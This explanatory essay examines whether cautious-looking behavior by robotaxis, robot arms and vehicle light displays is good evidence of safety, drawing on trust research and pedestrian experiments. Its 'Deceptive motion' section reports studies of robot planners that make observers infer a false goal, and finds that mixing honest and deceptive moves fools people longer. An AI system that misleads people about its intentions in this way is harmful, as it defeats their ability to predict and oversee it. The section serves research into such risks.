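# Is an AI system's visibly cautious behavior good evidence that it is safe?

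## What cautious behavior is evidence of

A delivery robot slows down beside a pedestrian, a driverless taxi yields at a crosswalk, and a chatbot refuses a request, hedges its answer or asks permission before deleting a file. People tend to take such visible caution as a sign of safety. A system is safe if its expected harm is low over all the situations it will meet, including rare ones. When a system already handles everyday situations well, much of the remaining harm comes from errors so infrequent that most users and bystanders never see one. How much visible caution can show about these rare failures depends partly on the machines and partly on the people watching them.

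In August 2026, a father was using a crosswalk on Sanchez Street in San Francisco with his two-year-old daughter when she fell. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a Waymo robotaxi had been waiting at a stop sign and was just starting into the intersection. The father ran forward with the stroller and put himself between the car and the child, and the car stopped about 13 feet away. He said that the car seemed to have detected them and had displayed a signal that it would yield, but that he had not waited to see whether it would. He believed it could easily have killed her. Waymo says the car had already stopped before he pushed the stroller in front of it.

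If Waymo is right, someone on the sidewalk can conclude from the stop that the car can detect a small child on the ground in the morning light and brake for her, at least this once. That is worth knowing, since a car that could not do this would be a danger on every block. But the onlooker has learned very little about what the same car does when a police officer waves it through a red light. A cautious-looking act is also not always harmless. Maxwell mentions an empty Waymo in Denver that stopped suddenly in the middle of a street and set off a chain-reaction crash among three human-driven cars. Police found the Waymo not at fault and cited one of the drivers for following too closely.

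### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is the willingness to be exposed to harm from a system because one expects it to behave well. This definition is adapted from one by the management researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), which *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) called the most widely accepted. Lee and See preferred to treat trust as an attitude, separate from reliance, which is behavior that depends on the system, such as stepping into the road. They argued that a person's beliefs about a machine shape trust, which in turn shapes the intention to rely on it, but that many things can stop the person from acting on that intention. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or decide that the benefit doesn't justify the effort.

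*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) points out that when the stakes are high, people may not rely even on a system they trust. The father on Sanchez Street did not rely on the yield signal at all. That does not mean he had distrusted Waymo's cars the day before. With a child on the ground, even a small chance of being wrong was too much.

Many studies ask people how much they trust a machine, but the harm depends on what they do. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a research review, lists two pedestrian studies that seem to disagree about how trust relates to crossing. In a virtual-reality experiment in Leeds with 20 participants, crossing depended mostly on the time gap in front of the automated vehicle and whether it yielded, and had no significant association with stated trust. In an online video survey of 589 people in China, those with more trust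 were more willing to cross. The results may well be compatible, because 20 people are too few to rule out a modest effect and the survey recorded intentions rather than actual crossing.

Trust ratings are also imprecise because people filling in a questionnaire mostly seem to give one overall verdict, even though theorists distinguish trust from perceived trustworthiness. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), participants judged fifteen AI predictions each, and their ratings of trust and perceived trustworthiness correlated at .93.

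Calibration is the match between how much people trust a system and how trustworthy it is. Overtrust is more trust than the system's reliability warrants, and Lee and See call the opposite error distrust. Their example of overtrust is the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. As an example of distrust, they describe how some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' benefits.

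Trust in a machine can be about right on average and still be wrong in the cases that matter. Lee and See describe trust as having poor resolution when large differences in a machine's capability make only small differences to trust. If one robotaxi fails ten times as often as another, the two will still look the same on nearly every day that anyone watches them, so an observer who judges by appearances will trust them about equally. Lee and See also describe the specificity of trust, the degree to which it distinguishes between a machine's functions and follows changes in its abilities from one situation to the next. Someone who has watched a car yield at a hundred crosswalks and concludes that it drives well in general has trust of low specificity, because that trust extends to flooded streets and police roadblocks, where they have not seen it drive.

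Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to calibration as a target because it presupposes a known and stable standard of actual trustworthiness against which to compare people's trust. They are writing about decision aids for open-ended problems, and safety on a street is easier to judge in one respect, since a collision either happens or does not. Their objection still has some force here, because when serious failures are rare, nobody knows the true failure rate, and any finding of overtrust rests on an estimate of it.

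### How far an observation should move an observer

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio, which here is the probability of an observation if the system is safe divided by its probability if the system is unsafe. The odds of safety after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. If cautious behavior is equally probable in both cases, the ratio is 1 and observing it doesn't change the odds.

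Suppose an observer thinks a robotaxi is equally likely to be safe or to have a rare, serious fault, and then sees it drive carefully for a week. Suppose 95 percent of safe cars would look careful all week, while the rest would have some harmless awkward moment. Suppose 90 percent of faulty cars would also look careful, because the fault rarely affects their driving. A careful week is then 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, times as likely from a safe car as from a faulty one. The probability that the car is safe rises from 50 percent to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 percent.

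Suppose engineers instead give the car a hard test designed to provoke the fault, and 95 percent of safe cars pass it but only 30 percent of faulty ones do. A pass has a likelihood ratio of about 3.2 and raises the probability that the car is safe to 76 percent. The table also shows what the observer should conclude if the car does badly.

| Observation | Probability if safe | Probability if faulty | Likelihood ratio | Probability of safety afterwards |
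|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful week | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Week with a lapse | 5% | 10% | 0.50 | 33% |
| Hard test passed | 95% | 30% | 3.17 | 76% |
| Hard test failed | 5% | 70% | 0.07 | 7% |

The numbers are invented, but in general, when faulty systems nearly always look fine, looking fine is only weak evidence that a system is safe. A single lapse may still be strong evidence that it is faulty. The hard test is informative because faulty cars usually fail it, even though safe cars do no better on it than in the ordinary week.

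The ratio also depends on how the observer suspects the system is unsafe. If the suspicion is that a car cannot detect pedestrians at all, one stop for a fallen toddler is strong evidence that it can. If a car that couldn't would have stopped only 5 percent of the time, by luck, the ratio is 19, and an observer who began at even odds should now be 95 percent confident that the car detects pedestrians. The same stop is almost no evidence about whether the car mishandles closed lanes, so the ratio for that suspicion is close to 1. The ratio for hesitation falls below 1 if cars with unreliable sensors hesitate more often than cars with good ones. Hesitation is then evidence that a car is less safe, even if it looks cautious.

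Small pieces of evidence sometimes add up over many weeks. If each week gave the fault an independent chance to appear, about 21 careful weeks would provide as much evidence as one pass of the hard test, and a full year of them would bring the observer's confidence to 94 percent.

But weeks on the same streets are not independent in this way. Suppose the fault appears only under some local condition, such as an odd junction, that exists in one of 19 neighborhoods. The fault shows every week in that neighborhood and never elsewhere. Safe and faulty cars are otherwise alike, each with a 95 percent chance of a week free of harmless awkwardness. A faulty car in a randomly chosen neighborhood then has the same 90 percent chance of a careful first week as before (0.95 × 18/19). An observer who stays in one place is 51 percent confident that the car is safe after one careful week, and still 51 percent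 confident after a year of them, because the first week already showed whether the fault could appear in that neighborhood.

Real observations lie somewhere between these extremes. If people estimate a whole state's average temperature from thermometers in their own town, the close agreement between readings may make them confident, but the readings agree because the thermometers are near each other. Similarly, a record without failures supports conclusions about conditions like those it covers, so the range of conditions matters as well as the length of the record. Fleet-wide crash statistics cover a wider range than an observer can see from one curb, which gives them an advantage and makes them a different kind of evidence from a polite stop. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 35 percent lower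 than that of human drivers in San Francisco and 76 percent lower in Phoenix.

### From cues to a verdict

Psychologists who study how people judge a quality they cannot see directly often use the lens model, which goes back to the work of Egon Brunswik. In this model, the quality produces visible cues, which a person combines into a judgment. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* includes a study in which physicians looked at biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease and estimated how long each would survive. The slides provided the cues, and the quality being judged was how many months each patient actually lived.

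Three correlations describe how such a judgment goes. Cue validity is how strongly a visible sign goes together with the hidden quality, which for present purposes is safety. Cue use is how strongly people's judgments, or their trust, follow that sign. Achievement is the correlation between the judgments and the truth. The usual mathematical version, set out in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, consists of two equations over the same cues:

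true quality = b₁ × cue 1 + b₂ × cue 2 + … + error

judgment = w₁ × cue 1 + w₂ × cue 2 + … + error

Each b is a cue's actual weight in predicting what is being judged, and each w is the weight the judge gives that cue. Judgment goes wrong when the two differ. In the simplest case, the cues are standardized and uncorrelated with each other, and the errors are uncorrelated too. Each b is then the cue's correlation with what is being judged, each w is its correlation with the judgment, and achievement is the sum of the products b × w.

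Suppose a smooth manner at crosswalks has a validity of 0.1 and performance in staged emergencies has a validity of 0.7. Two onlookers see both cues and follow them equally consistently. The first gives manner a weight of 0.7 and emergency performance a weight of 0.1, for an achievement of 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 0.14. The second reverses the weights, for an achievement of 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.50.

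Karelaia and Hogarth's *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008) pooled 249 task environments from 86 papers and found that people's judgments matched the true answers fairly well on average. That result may not extend to rare failures. Researchers can measure accuracy only where they have the true answer, and an onlooker who never sees a failure has no such answer to help them correct the weight they give a cue.

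Schlicker and colleagues applied the lens model to AI in their trustworthiness assessment model. A system has an actual trustworthiness, which nobody can observe directly. People infer a perceived trustworthiness from cues such as an accuracy figure in the manual, the system's response time, a particular output or a company's logo. For the inference to be accurate, relevant cues must exist, and the person must have access to them, notice them and weigh them appropriately.

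Their example of a cue that may be irrelevant is human likeness. People tend to trust humanlike machines more, but designers can make any system humanlike regardless of what it can do. The same doubt applies to a gentle approach speed or an apologetic tone, to the extent that designers can add it without adding the ability it suggests. As for how people weigh cues, Schlicker and colleagues cite research in which a few personal experiences influenced lay people more strongly than the results of large-scale testing did. In the earlier example, such people would give more weight to the week at the curb than to the hard test.

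People also take cues from others' assessments. Passengers interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) based some of their trust on government regulation, and trusted robotaxis more after staged testing that began in limited areas with safety operators. Such second-hand cues can give a bystander far more information than they could find alone. They can also mislead, as with the fraudulent data in the Volkswagen emissions scandal, which Schlicker and colleagues mention.

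The model is a conceptual proposal that does not rest on an experiment. Other papers have adopted it, including *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), which compares how students and staff perceive their university's chatbot and ChatGPT. In this model, actual trustworthiness depends on what a person needs. A tool that recognizes melanoma with 95 percent accuracy on light skin and 80 percent on dark skin may be good enough for one patient but not for another. Safety in the sense of expected harm is narrower, but it can also differ between people. For example, a robotaxi's passengers may face quite different risks from the child in the crosswalk.

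### What the inference needs

Onlookers can reliably conclude that a careful-looking car is safe only if its visible caution reflects the system's state, they weigh that caution correctly, and the car's ordinary behavior carries over to rare situations.

Whether a sign reflects the system's state depends on how engineers built the system. The yield signal on Sanchez Street was informative if the car displayed it because the software had detected the child and was going to hold the car still, but worthless if the car displayed it at every stop. In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022), Liao and Sundar say that a good trustworthiness cue must be relevant in this way, reflecting the system's ability, the intentions behind the system or the integrity of the process that produced it.

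People can give an AI system's visible behavior too little weight as well as too much. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people plan a course schedule with a human advisor. In some versions, the advisor overlooked an invalid course and an AI assistant visibly caught the mistake. Trust in the advisor fell, but trust in the assistant did not rise. Perhaps participants undervalued the correction, or perhaps they already expected the assistant to catch such mistakes and so had no reason to trust it more.

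Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) argue in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* that people need a working understanding of what a system can do and where it fails, and that without one they rely on prior attitudes and superficial cues. This plausibly describes most bystanders, who have never had a reason to learn how a robotaxi works.

Even when cautious behavior is genuine and correctly weighed, it is evidence only about the situation in which it appeared. Waymo's cars keep meeting situations they have no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). In November 2026, shortly after California had banned the company's robotaxis from its freeways, Waymo recalled them over trouble with closed freeway lanes and with intersections under manual control, as Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. In one of the incidents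 behind the ban, a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. That car may well have yielded properly to pedestrians before then, but this would not have shown how it would respond to a roadblock.

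## How robots move so that people can read their intentions

Roboticists have worked out mathematically how to plan a robot's movements so that a person watching will guess early what it is reaching for or which side it will pass on. Such a robot often looks considerate, because it commits early to one side of a hallway or swings its hand wide of an object it is not going to take.

### Predictable and legible motion

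*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) separated two properties that roboticists had often treated as one. Predictable motion matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. Legible motion lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares the difference to that between a diary, which people write in their usual handwriting, and a note for someone else, which they write more carefully.

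Suppose two bottles stand close together on a table and a robot reaches for the one on the right. The predictable movement is a straight line, but it starts out much like a straight line to the left-hand bottle, so a person waiting to take whichever bottle the robot leaves cannot yet tell which one that will be. The legible movement curves out to the right. Few people would expect the detour, but it shows almost at once that the robot is probably not reaching for the left-hand bottle.

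Predictability and legibility conflict only when the situation is ambiguous. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, give an example without conflict, in which a robot in a corridor could be heading for either end. An efficient path toward one end leads away from the other, so the most predictable movement is also the most legible.

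### How an observer infers a goal

Dragan and Srinivasa assume in their model that people expect a robot to move efficiently. A cost function, C, gives each path a number, which is lower for more efficient paths. They mostly use a cost based on squared speed, which favors smooth, direct movement. The most predictable path to a goal is the one with the lowest cost, and a path's predictability score is exp(−C).

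An observer who does not know the goal has to reason backward from the part of the path they have seen. Let S be the starting position, Q the current position, and V(X, G) the lowest possible cost of getting from X to goal G. The probability of G is then

P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−C[path so far] − V(Q, G)) / exp(−V(S, G))

P(G) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and Z makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1. If G is the goal, the cost the robot has wasted is its cost so far, plus the minimum cost of finishing, minus the minimum cost of the whole trip. So each goal's probability is proportional to P(G) × exp(−waste).

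Suppose two goals, A and B, seemed equally likely at the start, and the path so far has wasted 0.2 units for A and 1.5 for B. The two terms are then exp(−0.2), or 0.82, and exp(−1.5), or 0.22, so the observer should give A a probability of 0.82/(0.82 + 0.22), or about 79 percent. The movement's likelihood ratio, the measure used earlier for safety, is about 3.7 in favor of A.

If the robot had taken a direct path to A, by this point it would have wasted nothing if its goal were A and only 0.3 units if its goal were B. The observer would then have put the probability of A at just 57 percent. The 0.2-unit detour has made the robot's goal a good deal clearer.

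A path's legibility score is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal along the way, with more weight on the early part:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) can be T − t, the time remaining in a movement of length T. The table continues the example with invented probabilities for later in the movement, and it uses three moments instead of integrating over the whole movement.

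| Point along the path | Weight | Probability of A, direct path | Probability of A, bowed path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 3 | 57% | 79% |
| Halfway | 2 | 70% | 90% |
| Three quarters | 1 | 95% | 97% |
| Legibility score | | 0.68 | 0.86 |

To generate legible motion, the planning software starts from the direct path and repeatedly bends it in whatever direction raises the legibility score. This optimization led the robot to exaggerate its movements, a standard technique in animation, although Dragan and Srinivasa never programmed it to do so.

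The score sets no stopping point, however, so with two goals and this cost function, the software can keep bending the path outward indefinitely. The modeled observer considers only the goals on the list, but a real person who sees an arm swing far off to one side may decide that it is malfunctioning or doing something else entirely. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit the path's cost and call the paths within that limit a trust region. The name refers to where engineers can trust the model, not to people's trust in the robot.

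### Tests with observers

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two nearby objects. Participants who knew the goal drew the path they expected, watched a video and rated how well it matched. Those who did not know the goal stopped the video as soon as they thought they could tell what it was.

People identified the goal better from the legible paths. On a score that rewarded early correct answers, they averaged 6.75 with the legible paths and 5.73 with the predictable ones, while random guessing would have earned about 2.5. The predictable paths matched people's expectations better, by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. Both effects were small, with the type of path explaining about 2 percent of the variation in each measure.

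For HERB, the predictable path did not match people's expectations better than the path designed to reveal the goal. The researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach and got five different answers. One person thought the hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another thought that a robot would be more careful than a human. The second answer shows a risk in judging a robot by its manner. This person expected care before seeing the robot move, and could easily have seen it in a detour that the planner had added to reveal the goal.

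A further experiment tested the trust region with seven paths for the dot, from the direct one to one with a cost limit of 320, and collected 297 usable responses. Legibility rose up to a limit of 40 and then stopped improving. It did not fall significantly at higher limits, although the researchers had expected it to. With the most exaggerated path, people tended to answer either almost immediately or at the end, so the measure could miss confusion in between.

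The researchers then showed 90 people only the first half of a path. People were more confident and more often right with the limit of 40 than with the direct path or the limit of 320. Those who saw the most exaggerated path were also more inclined to think the dot was going to neither object. Some exaggeration helps, but too much makes people doubt that they understand the robot.

### Disagreement about exaggeration

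Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018) found in *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions* that exaggeration could be counterproductive. They first asked 14 people to reach for one of two bottles and show their choice by movement alone. Compared with ordinary reaching, the participants took longer (750 milliseconds instead of 650), opened their hands fully earlier in the movement, and often changed their grip. They hardly exaggerated their paths. Two people in the pilot phase did so markedly, but they already knew about the research.

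The team then gave a simulated robot arm every combination of these four cues and showed the videos to 30 people. The score was the fraction of the video that had played when a person guessed correctly, with wrong answers counted as 1, so lower was better. The average was 0.533 without any cues, 0.629 with exaggeration alone (the worst result), and 0.444 with all four cues (the best). Exaggeration seems to have helped only when combined with other cues, especially the change of grip.

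The team suggests that one reason may be that the videos were filmed from a single viewpoint with poor depth. *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, by Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, makes this plausible. A swing to the right is obvious from across the table but barely visible to someone sitting beside the robot. Their planner calculates how the path will look from the observer's position, and for an observer at the side it exaggerates the upward motion instead. In large user studies, such paths were significantly more legible than ones planned for an observer who sees everything. When several people are watching a robot, its intentions may therefore be clear to one of them and ambiguous to another.

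Exaggerated motion can also convey the wrong information. Goyal and colleagues had 45 people walk up and down a hallway two meters wide while a robot came toward them. Motion that revealed the robot's destination worked no better than motion with no legibility, because a pedestrian does not need to know where the robot is going. Motion that revealed the side on which the robot would pass did help. In those conditions, the person and the robot were on course to pass at a comfortable distance by 1.2 to 1.6 seconds before their closest approach, compared with 0.3 seconds without legibility and 0.1 seconds when the motion revealed the destination.

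### Trust and comfort

Online observers have nothing at stake, so in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders next to a real robot. The robot fetched a colored cup and the person gathered the matching ingredients. The sooner people could tell which cup the arm was reaching for, the sooner they could start. Each participant worked with legible, predictable and functional motion. In functional motion, the arm reached the cup without hitting anything but took an erratic route.

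In the ambiguous order used as the test, people recognized the cup 33 percent sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. The whole task did not take significantly less time. Some people identified the right cup early but then looked back at the robot to check, which suggests that they did not fully rely on their inference.

Participants rated functional motion significantly lower than legible or predictable motion on every scale, including those for trust and for safety and comfort. Ratings for legible and predictable motion did not differ significantly, and those for safety were about the same. Dragan (2015) concludes in *Legible Robot Motion Planning* that predictability and legibility increased measures such as trust and comfort. That is true relative to functional motion, but the researchers had generated several functional paths and used the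 least legible, so the comparison was with a rather poor example. The study does not show that people trust a robot more when it makes its goal clear than when it moves as expected, although 18 participants are too few to rule out a modest difference.

Even the erratic arm did not frighten people much. They kept working while it moved, and complained mainly that it was hard to coordinate with. The researchers suggest that participants may have overtrusted the robot because they were in a laboratory.

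Participants also tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable than the direct path, which was designed to be predictable, and some described the direct path as inefficient. Yet when 16 other people watched videos without having to infer anything, they chose the direct path as the one they had expected about 70 percent of the time. People apparently came to see a movement as natural when it made their job easier.

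More recent papers give mixed evidence on whether legible motion increases trust. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) lists earlier studies in which it improved trust, comfort and perceived safety. But in *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026), Cohen, Bharath and colleagues found that such motion improved understanding but did not significantly increase trust. They showed 210 people short videos of a four-legged robot that leaned into turns or crouched to yield. After each clip, participants predicted the robot's next action and rated how far they would trust it to move safely around people.

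When the robot gave no signal, about 14 percent of people's predictions were right, roughly what guessing among the six possible answers would give. Body movement raised this to about 44 percent, and written or spoken announcements raised it above 80 percent. Trust did not differ significantly between the conditions. It fell only slightly when signals conflicted, as when the text announced a right turn while the body turned left. At least one of those signals had to be wrong, which was a reason to trust the robot less. Trust ratings in this study seem to have been a poor guide to how well people understood the robot or how consistent its signals were.

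Legible motion can also change how people move without changing how they rate the robot. Goyal and colleagues repeated their hallway experiment with 45 people who were listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. Their ratings of the robot no longer differed significantly between conditions, but they still settled into a comfortable pass 1.8 to 2.4 seconds before the closest approach with the two legible strategies tested, compared with 0.8 seconds without legibility.

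The undistracted walkers gave the two strategies that adapted to the pedestrian higher ratings for competence, about 5.7 out of 9 compared with 5.05 without legibility. With these strategies the robot also did a larger share of the collision avoidance, so people may have rated it higher as much for getting out of the way as for being clear.

### Deceptive motion

If engineers can calculate what an observer will infer, they can also make that inference wrong. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2014), in *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion*, used the same model of the observer to generate movements that conceal the robot's goal. The planner now looks for the path that minimizes

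∫ P(true goal | path up to t) dt

With two possible goals, this means maximizing the probability the observer assigns to the wrong one. In the earlier example, a robot going to B could take the path that wastes 0.2 units if the goal is A and 1.5 if it is B. The observer would reason as before and be 79 percent confident that the robot was going to A.

*Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015), the journal version, reports tests of this method on people. In an online test, 234 participants watched a dot move part of the way and guessed its goal. Those who saw the planner's deceptive path guessed wrong significantly more often than those who saw a direct path. The deception wore off near the end, when 65 percent guessed correctly. In a test with 313 people, paths that exaggerated toward the wrong goal fooled more of them than paths that stayed ambiguous or switched back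 and forth. The method also worked on a robot arm in a test with 120 people. Some of those it deceived explained that the arm's first movement would have been inefficient if it were going for the other bottle, which is the inference the model predicts.

People can learn to see through a robot's repeated deception, but they may learn more slowly if the robot is sometimes honest. In one experiment, 51 people each watched six rounds of a robot's movements. A robot that always exaggerated toward the wrong goal fooled everyone in the first round but had lost much of its effect by the sixth. Another robot mixed deceptive rounds with honest ones, so people kept believing its movements, and it fooled them more often overall than a robot that always exaggerated or one that always moved ambiguously.

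In a separate experiment, 12 people tried to grab a bottle before the robot reached it. The robot moved honestly in two practice rounds and then deceptively. Afterward, ratings of its trustworthiness fell, but only seven people thought the deception was intentional. Of the other five, two believed a programmer had scripted the movement, and three thought the arm had to move that way, including one who said it had to stretch out. People may thus excuse a misleading movement as mechanically necessary, much as the people making tea came to see a detour as natural.

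Few manufacturers have a reason to make a household robot pretend to reach for the wrong bottle, but the experiments show that a clear, confident-looking movement can mislead people if the software is designed to do so. An observer cannot tell from a single movement whether the software planned it to make the robot's true goal seem more likely or a false one.

### What legible motion leaves out

Even when legible motion is honest, it shows only which goal the robot is pursuing. The formula contains a list of goals and a cost for each path, but no term for whether the robot has identified the objects correctly, whether its gripper will hold, or whether the goal is sensible. For example, a robot that mistakes a person's hand for a bottle can still make it clear that it is reaching for the hand.

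If two robots share a planner but one has a vision system that makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 reaches, they will move alike on all the other reaches. A legible reach shows which bottle a robot is going for, but both robots are almost equally likely to produce one, so it is very weak evidence about whether the robot has the vision fault.

In these experiments, the robots were given information they would otherwise have had to sense for themselves. In the hallway studies, participants wore helmets with markers that a motion-capture system tracked, so the robot did not have to find them with its own sensors. People who rated the robot as competent were responding to good planning based on nearly perfect information. With a poor camera, the same planner would look just as competent whenever the camera happened to be right. In the tea experiment, the researchers had fixed the cups' positions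 and order in advance, and the robot did not have to respond to the person at all.

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) treats a robot's past performance (competency) and how it is moving now (legibility) as separate factors.

Making a robot's goal clear can even reduce its physical margin for error. Dragan and Srinivasa give an example in which the planner also has to avoid an obstacle. To distinguish the intended goal from the other one, the planner chooses a path that passes much closer to the obstacle than the direct path, which leaves less room if the robot has misjudged where the obstacle is.

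Legible motion can still make people safer. Someone who sees early that a robot arm is coming toward their hand can pull the hand away, whatever caused the mistake. This works only if the person is watching and has time to react, so legible motion offers little protection against a fault that appears suddenly at the end of a normal-looking movement.

A robot's motion sometimes reveals part of what it has understood. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot that helps a person steer its arm toward an object. The arm's movements show which object the robot has inferred the person wants. Ratings of intuitiveness rose from 5.08 to 8.25 and users' effort fell by 27 percent, though the task took 12 percent longer. Users can check the robot's inference because they know what they want. A pedestrian who doesn't know what is behind a parked van can't check what a robot has detected there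 in the same way.

Engineers can also make a robot's movements reflect its uncertainty. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that motion become more predictable as uncertainty increases, and that the robot yield or ask for clarification when movement alone cannot resolve an ambiguity. Hesitation in such a robot would indicate only the perceptual uncertainty that its software had registered. The arm would not hesitate if the vision system were wrong, with high confidence, about the hand and the bottle.

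## Lights and signs on driverless vehicles

A driverless car can turn on a light or sign to signal that it will yield before it has begun to slow down, whereas a robot arm that curves toward the right-hand bottle has already begun to reach for it. These external displays, also called external human–machine interfaces (eHMIs), are mainly meant to replace the eye contact, nods and hand gestures that pedestrians lose when nobody is driving. In *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026) reviewed 620 publications on the subject and traced the first known patent to Google in 2013. Companies have since shown concept cars that smile at pedestrians, look at them with artificial eyes or project a crosswalk onto the road.

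### Announcing a stop and making one

Pedestrians already learn a lot from motion cues, such as a car's speed, distance and braking. Braking also makes the car less dangerous. A car that approaches at 48 km/h and brakes at 3 meters per second squared loses about 22 percent of its speed and 40 percent of its kinetic energy in one second, so if it does hit someone, it will hit them less hard. A light on the grille doesn't slow the car, and software can turn it on while the brakes are off.

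A car that brakes may not stop, since it may only be slowing for a bend before speeding up again. But a pedestrian can keep watching its speed, and the danger decreases as the car slows. If a display comes on before the car brakes, the pedestrian cannot yet check the display against a change in speed.

Some display messages can be wrong more easily than others. "I am braking" is true whenever the brakes are on. "I am yielding to you" is true only if the software has detected the pedestrian reading it and will keep the car out of their way until they have crossed. "Walk" is good advice only if no other car is coming in the next lane. According to Tran and colleagues, reviewers of the research broadly agree that displays should describe what the car is doing and not tell people what to do, even though participants in some experiments preferred instructions.

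### When the light is wrong

Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, tested how pedestrians respond to a false signal. They used a nine-by-four-meter simulator at the University of Leeds, where people could walk around and see a virtual street. Sixty students and university employees, aged 18 to 35, each encountered 50 approaching cars and decided whether to cross a single-lane road.

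The car came around a blind corner at 48 km/h. In every block of 12 trials, it yielded eight times and drove on four times. A pulsing white band of light around the car came on in six of the eight yielding trials and in no other trials. For half the participants, the band lit up one second before the car started to brake, and for the other half, one second after. The consent form stated that a lit band meant the car was yielding, while an unlit car might or might not yield.

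In trials 37 and 50, the band lit up when the car was 38 meters away, but the car kept going at full speed and reached the participant about 2.8 seconds later. Before trial 37, each participant had seen 18 correct signals in the main trials and no false ones.

The researchers excluded seven people who were on the road, or already across it, in more than six of the 18 trials in which the car did not yield. Some had let the virtual car run over them, which the researchers considered unrealistic. Five came from the late-light group and two from the early-light group, leaving 25 and 28 people respectively. The results were generally similar when all 60 participants were included.

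In the first failure trial, 19 of the 53 remaining participants (36 percent) were on the road when the car passed. Some were more than a meter into the road, so the car hit them. Others stepped out, noticed that the car was not slowing and stepped back. In the 12 earlier trials when the car drove on with its light band off, the same 53 people were on the road only four times in 636 encounters. The car's speed was the same in both cases, so the light probably explains most of the difference.

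The researchers had expected the early-light group to be more easily misled, but the groups did about equally badly, with 10 of 28 people on the road in the early-light group and 9 of 25 in the late-light group. The late-light group also had the car's speed as a clue. In their earlier trials, the car had already slowed to about 40 km/h or less when the light band came on, but in the failure trial it was still going 48 km/h. The nine people on the road either did not notice the difference or relied more on the light.

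In the second failure trial, five of the 25 people in the late-light group were on the road when the car passed, compared with none of the 28 in the early-light group. The difference was statistically significant (p = .019), but the researchers had predicted the opposite. They speculate that the early-light group had learned to wait and check that the car was slowing, because an early light leaves time to check and still cross soon. People who see a late light lose most of its benefit if they wait. This explanation is plausible, but the result depends on five people, and the researchers say it needs replication.

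Participants rated their trust from 1 to 10 after every trial. Average trust was between 1.6 and 2.4 after the failures, while perceived risk was between 7.8 and 8.9. Ratings partly recovered as soon as the light worked correctly again. In the 12 trials after the first failure, the early-light group trusted the car significantly less than in the 12 before it. The fall in the late-light group was not quite significant (p = .057). Both groups also stepped into the road later than before. Only the early-light group, whose trust had clearly fallen, had nobody caught on the road the second time.

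The paper describes participants as misusing the display, which may be a little unfair. The researchers had told them that a lit band meant the car was yielding, and that had been true 18 times in a row. In the experiment, nobody could be hurt, there was no engine noise, and only one car was on the road. On a real street, people might be more careful, or they might be distracted and check even less. Still, the experiment shows that many people will act on a light even when the car's movement contradicts it.

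A display can mislead people even when it is working properly. Kaleefathullah and colleagues give the example of a car that lights up because it is about to stop for someone farther down the road. A closer pedestrian sees the light, thinks the car is stopping for them and steps out.

In a large city, a display could look flawless to almost everyone who uses it and still put people in danger every day. As an invented example, suppose a display is wrong once in 10,000 times and a pedestrian relies on it four times a day. That person would meet a false signal about once every seven years. In a city with 100,000 such pedestrians, there would be about 40 false signals a day. If 36 percent of people stepped out, as in Leeds, about 14 people a day would depend on the car's emergency braking or on noticing in time.

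### Smaller experiments on malfunctions

In an earlier experiment, nobody stepped out in front of the car, but very few people took part. Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019), in *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, asked 18 people in virtual-reality headsets to decide 12 times whether to cross in front of a car. A green person on the front of the car meant it would stop, and a yellow hand meant it would not. For nine participants, the display was wrong in the ninth trial. The researchers alternated between the two possible errors, so only four or five people saw a green person on a car that kept going.

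None of the nine stepped into the road, but this does not really conflict with the Leeds experiment. If each person had a 36 percent chance of being misled, as in Leeds, there would be an 11 to 17 percent chance that nobody in a group of four or five was misled. The car was also slower, at 30 km/h, which gave people more time to notice that it was not stopping.

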